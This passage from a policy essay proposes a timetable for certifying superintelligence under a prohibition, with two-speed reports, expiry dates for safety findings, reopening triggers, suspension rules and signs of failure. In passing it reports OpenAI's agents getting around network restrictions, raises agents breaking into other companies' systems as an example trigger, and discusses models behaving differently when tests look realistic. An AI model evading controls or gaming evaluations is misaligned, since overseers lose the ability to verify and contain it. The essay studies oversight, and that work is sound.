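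The problem would show if a model did well in tests but badly in real use, or if its behaviour changed when the test looked more realistic. Developers have tried to address it by experimenting with adversarially designed training processes. Anthropic relies partly on this experience in its August report, but concludes from it only that severe, hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

Evaluators can also wait for evidence from real use. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. This is reasonable for a model that many people already use, but a prohibited superintelligence would produce no such evidence because nobody could use it.

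### A quick opinion and a scientific consensus

METR's October verdict was a careful opinion by three named people about one company's models. It might be correct, but it falls well short of the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

The number of people is the easiest part to fix. But if sixty experts endorsed a verdict after reading the same redacted report, their agreement would add little evidence. Other scientists need to be able to examine the data, try different methods and publish their disagreements. There isn't time for this in a quick assessment, and confidentiality may prevent it permanently.

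Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has an established way to measure whether advanced AI would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She therefore wants outside evaluators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible.

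Cotra argues that publishing would let companies learn from each other's safety work, let outside scientists join the debate, and let everyone judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. Publication would also make it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly evaluator. But some of the same evidence could help competitors build more capable models.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach suggests a quick opinion can contribute to a broader one. METR published it on 26 August 2026, and within four weeks the UN panel used it in its September brief, which critics then challenged. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its code or prompts.

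However, even with complete openness, the October verdict wouldn't cover superintelligence. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the July models couldn't do enough harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and by definition it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence.

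## Set the timetable: expiry dates, reopening triggers and two speeds

Governments and scientists could decide slowly what would count as safe, and a standing committee could check quickly whether a particular system qualifies. This would combine the political weight of an IPCC-style report with the speed of a standing committee. Every finding would need an expiry date, and the committee would need a way to reopen it early.

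### Two reports at different speeds

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on who should assess the risks of AI. The paper that followed, by Pouget and colleagues, proposed two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, with governments closely involved, covering the benefits of AI and many kinds of risk. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year and limit it to the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no control over the text.

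They proposed two reports because no single report could meet all the demands. Involving many governments gives a report political force, but each one slows the work and brings its own priorities. Some countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its extreme risks. Peer review makes evidence more reliable, but a report that relied on it would leave out much of the newest data, which companies hold. Forecasts and scenarios are also easier to write without governments involved.

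The annual report would need a permanent host, and the paper compared three candidates. "Robustness" here means that political and commercial disputes wouldn't distort the work.

| Candidate host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
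| International Science Council, a non-governmental body | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The OECD already publishes technical reports every year, but China probably couldn't join the work as an equal partner. The International Science Council has members around the world, but it often raises money project by project and might have less influence with companies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a shorter account of the proposal, says there was no obvious choice. It calls time the biggest challenge, since the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report.

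Pouget and colleagues wanted the two groups to share advisers and hold joint events, and suggested that the UN could formally request the annual report. But they warned against tying the reports too closely. If the annual report had to wait for the UN process, a dispute there would delay it, and its writers would come under pressure to make their findings match. The UN shouldn't rely on the annual report alone either, because governments that felt left out might then reject the UN's report too.

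Governments have since followed only half of this plan. The International AI Safety Report became the fast, independent report, although none of the three candidates has taken it over. But the UN also chose a fast report by independent scientists. Pouget and colleagues had feared that this choice would sacrifice the UN's main advantage, its ability to get governments to agree.

There are now two fast reports and no slow one. That may be enough for warnings, but a safety certificate needs the government commitment that the slow report was supposed to provide. For a certificate, somebody also has to decide which report prevails if the two disagree. Pouget and colleagues didn't have to decide this, because neither report would have had any legal effect.

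### How long a finding can stand

The growth formula can be turned around to give an expiry date. If *g* is the growth in capability that a finding can tolerate and *d* is the doubling time, the finding can stand for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*g*)

counted from the evidence cut-off. Suppose a finding remains good enough until the time horizon has quadrupled. Then *g* is 4, which is two doublings, so *T* is 7.2 months at METR's latest rate and 14 months at the slow end of the UN panel's range.

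Publication takes part of that time. In the table, the first figure in each range is based on a doubling time of 3.6 months and the second on a doubling time of seven months.

| Tolerated growth (*g*) | Maximum age of the evidence | Time left after a 2-month publication lag | Time left after a 6-month publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.1–4.1 months | 0.1–2.1 months | None |
| 2-fold | 3.6–7 months | 1.6–5 months | 0–1 month |
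| 4-fold | 7.2–14 months | 5.2–12 months | 1.2–8 months |
| 10-fold | 12–23 months | 10–21 months | 6–17 months |

With the IPCC's six-month lag between evidence cut-off and publication, a certificate valid for only one doubling would expire before it was published at the fast rate. The validity period still has to start at the cut-off, because if it started at publication, every delay in approval would let governments rely on older evidence.

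The formula is only an illustration, and the assessors would have to choose *g* by judgement because it can't be calculated. Suppose a finding of safety rests on a model being unable to complete a dangerous project that would take an expert 108 hours. The longest time horizon is now 27 hours. With *g* = 4, the finding would expire only when the horizon reached 108 hours, and by then a model would complete the project half the time. For a catastrophic project, even one success in a hundred could be too many, so the assessors would need a much smaller *g* and therefore an earlier expiry date.

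The formula works best for findings that depend on what models can't do, such as METR's October verdict on Anthropic. A finding that depends on a training method could become invalid as soon as the developer changes the method, even if capabilities have hardly grown.

Errors in the doubling time affect an expiry date less than a long forecast, because *T* is proportional to *d*. Changing *d* from 3.6 to 4 months cut the projected growth over a six-year IPCC interval by more than three quarters, but it would move the expiry date in the *g* = 4 example only from 7.2 to 8 months.

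A prohibition that slowed progress would allow longer periods. For evidence to last the full 78 months with *g* = 4, the time horizon would have to take at least 39 months to double.

When a certificate expires, the prohibition applies again. Finke's five-year term does the opposite, because there the limits themselves expire if governments can't agree.

### What should reopen a finding early

An expiry date works if progress is fairly steady, but some changes come suddenly. A reopening trigger is an event, defined in advance, that forces a fresh look at a finding before its expiry date. The experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* couldn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that updates shouldn't depend on the calendar alone. A fixed schedule can be too slow when the evidence changes quickly and can waste effort when it doesn't.

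| Trigger | Example | Why the finding may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold | A model passes a test that every earlier model failed | The assessors assumed that models couldn't do this |
| A new training method | A developer starts to rely on a different kind of reinforcement learning | The safety tests covered models with different training |
| A serious incident | AI agents break into another company's systems | A safeguard has failed in real use |
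| A failed replication | A second team repeats an important safety test and gets a worse result | The original evidence may be wrong |

Somebody has to notice each of these events. The committee can run the capability tests itself and should pay for replications, since few researchers will volunteer to repeat someone else's work. But only the developer knows when its training method changes, so the agreement has to require developers to report any change.

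Incidents need a shared reporting system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that a neutral third party collect the reports, on the model of NASA's aviation safety reporting system. It also recommends legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it, because otherwise companies have good reason to keep quiet.

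They also recommended keeping a list of the assumptions behind every risk estimate, with the evidence for each and how confident the assessors are in it. This would help the committee act on these reports. When OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions, for example, a committee with such a list could have looked up every finding that assumed those restrictions would work.

The committee has to set the thresholds before it sees the results, or it can explain any result away. It also shouldn't make them too sensitive. If every new model counted as a trigger, the committee would reopen findings every few weeks and might stop taking the triggers seriously.

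### Slow to grant, quick to suspend

If the slow and fast processes disagree, the safer answer should apply. Granting a certificate would take the full procedure, including a vote by governments, but the standing committee could suspend a certificate on its own as soon as it had reason to suspect the finding no longer held. The EU panel's alerts and the emergency limits in Scher and colleagues' agreement follow a similar rule.

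The US government has shown that a quick restriction needn't be permanent. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities. The restrictions on Fable 5 have since ended. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, to allow time for capability assessments, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. But these were American companies dealing with their own government, and an international committee would find it much harder to suspend a certificate that a powerful country wanted to keep.

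One objection is that this rule favours a permanent prohibition. A single cautious committee could undo in a day what governments took years to agree, and it could always find a reason for concern. If each month brought a 5% chance of a false alarm, the committee would wrongly suspend nearly one certificate in five within four months. An expiry date makes this worse, because if assessment and approval together took longer than *T*, even a safe system could never get a valid certificate. These delays would harm people who might have lived longer with the help of a safe superintelligence.

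The reply is that the committee can reverse a mistaken suspension, but perhaps nobody could reverse the effects of a mistaken certificate. That justifies treating the two decisions differently, but the committee's power still needs limits:

- A suspension should lapse after 60 days, say, unless the committee publishes its evidence and votes to continue.
- The committee should decide every application by a fixed date.
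- A refusal should state what evidence would change the answer.
- Before adopting the rules, governments should check that a safe system could get through the procedure in time.

These limits would keep a ban from becoming permanent by accident, but it will still continue, however fair the procedure, if nobody ever finds strong enough evidence of safety. Anyone who supports a ban until there is scientific consensus has to accept that possibility. A government that wants a permanent ban whatever the evidence should argue for one openly rather than set a test that no system can pass.

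Suspension also works only while people can still stop the system. Each certificate should therefore cover only one stage. The stages might be training up to a stated limit, then testing in isolation, then wider use, and the evidence from each would help the committee decide on the next.

### One timetable from start to finish

The timetable below uses *g* = 4 and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. It assumes the prohibition is already in force when the work begins, since companies might otherwise build superintelligence before the first report comes out.

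| Month | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Create the body, appoint the standing committee and fix the reporting dates | Governments |
| 3–24 | Test existing models and publish warnings | Standing committee |
| 24 | Publish the baseline report, which defines the tests for a certificate | Scientists write it and governments approve the summary line by line |
| 28, then every four months | Publish an interim update that gives the status of every main finding | Standing committee |
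| 30 | Evidence cut-off for the first application | Standing committee |
| 31 | Publish a provisional finding, with votes and dissents | Standing committee |
| 31–32 | Collect public comments and repeat the most important tests | Outside scientists |
| 32 | Send the final finding to governments | Standing committee |
| 33 | Accept or reject the finding without changing its wording | Governments |
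| 37 | The certificate expires | Nobody, because expiry is automatic |

Governments would do their hard bargaining over the baseline report, which would have to settle the tests, the tolerated growth, the reopening triggers and the voting rule. These should change more slowly than the models do, so two years is more reasonable for this report than for a description of current systems. It would still be ambitious, since even the IPCC's 1.5°C report took two years to finish after its outline.

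If line-by-line approval proved too slow, governments could copy IPBES, the UN-linked biodiversity panel, whose assessments take about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments help set the scope and approve the summary, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. The panel also forms working groups as it needs them and accepts some evidence not published in journals. Pouget and colleagues note that this flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

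The tests in the baseline report should rest on cautious estimates. Many current risk models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so the workshop on risk modelling warned that they may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be enough to choose between two safeguards, but not to declare a system safe.

Applications would open only on dates fixed in advance, because every extra review is another chance to pass an unsafe system by mistake. In the example, the certificate takes effect three months after the evidence cut-off and lasts just over four months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would last 11 months.

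To avoid a gap, the committee would have to stop accepting evidence for a renewal three months before the old certificate expired. A new cut-off is due every *T* minus the publication lag, here 4.2 months, so a single project would need nearly three full reviews a year. If a renewal came late, the developer would have to save its partly trained model and stop training until governments had voted.

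The timetable would not work if progress were much faster. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, the worst case suggested by the data from inside Anthropic, *T* would be 3.6 months and the certificate would expire about 18 days after the vote. Governments would then have to slow development further or refuse to issue certificates that depend on limited capabilities.

The next table compares this scheme with the IPCC's reports, assuming that governments would replace the baseline every three years and that the publication lag would be six months.

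| | Age of the evidence | Participation | Government commitment | Exposure to veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPCC cycle | 6 months to 6½ years or more | Very broad, with hundreds of authors and open expert review | Strong, since governments approve every sentence of the summary | High, over both the text and the schedule |
| IPCC special report | Months on publication, then rising with no fixed replacement date | Broad, but with fewer authors and less time | Strong, for the same reason | High over the text, but a firm deadline discourages delay |
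| Baseline report | 6 months to 3½ years | Broad, if governments pay for poorer countries to take part | Strong on the tests for a certificate | High, but it can't block warnings about current systems |
| Certificate | 3 to 7 months | Narrow, with one month for outside comment | Moderate, since governments only vote yes or no | Governments can block a certificate, but not a suspension or an expiry |

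The certificate would use much newer evidence than an IPCC report does, but fewer people would have examined it. A month is very little time for a government with few AI specialists, though permanent technical staff could follow the tests before the provisional finding came out.

A government that had approved the tests line by line would find it harder to disown a result it disliked, but it could still argue that the committee had applied them badly. An assessment on so short a timetable cannot get as much commitment from governments as the IPCC does.

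The voting rule will probably be the hardest thing to agree on. If the vote must be unanimous, any government can keep the prohibition in place for reasons unrelated to safety. With a simple majority, governments could approve a system that a major AI power considers dangerous, and that country might leave the agreement. A large majority that must include the United States and China seems the most realistic choice, because companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Smaller countries would have good reason to resent giving those two a veto.

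### Signs that the scheme is failing

Some failures would show up in the committee's own records, so an outside reviewer could check for them every year.

- Certificates stay in force after their expiry dates because a renewal is late and nobody wants to stop an expensive project.
- The committee raises a capability threshold soon after a model passes it.
- The time from evidence cut-off to vote grows with each application, even though the tests haven't changed.
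- Updates stop appearing, or mark more and more findings as "not examined".
- Nobody explains how the committee chooses its subjects. Tucker and colleagues already ask why the UN panel devoted its first brief to the OpenAI incident, and they criticise the panel for its opacity.
- The rules of procedure are unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the vague resolution that set up the UN panel didn't explain how to settle them, while the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of governments that does.
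- Too many members depend on the companies they assess. Four of the UN panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at big US technology firms, which may be manageable on a panel that only publishes reports but would be a serious problem for decisions on certificates.
- Every application succeeds, or none does.

A long run of refusals would be the hardest of these to interpret, because it could mean either that the rules are impossible to meet or that no system has been safe enough. To help tell which, governments could put an old, weak model through the whole procedure. It would pass the safety tests mostly because it can't do much harm, so this wouldn't show whether the tests are fair to a capable system. But if the paperwork, replications and vote still took longer than *T*, the refusals would be at least partly due to the procedure.
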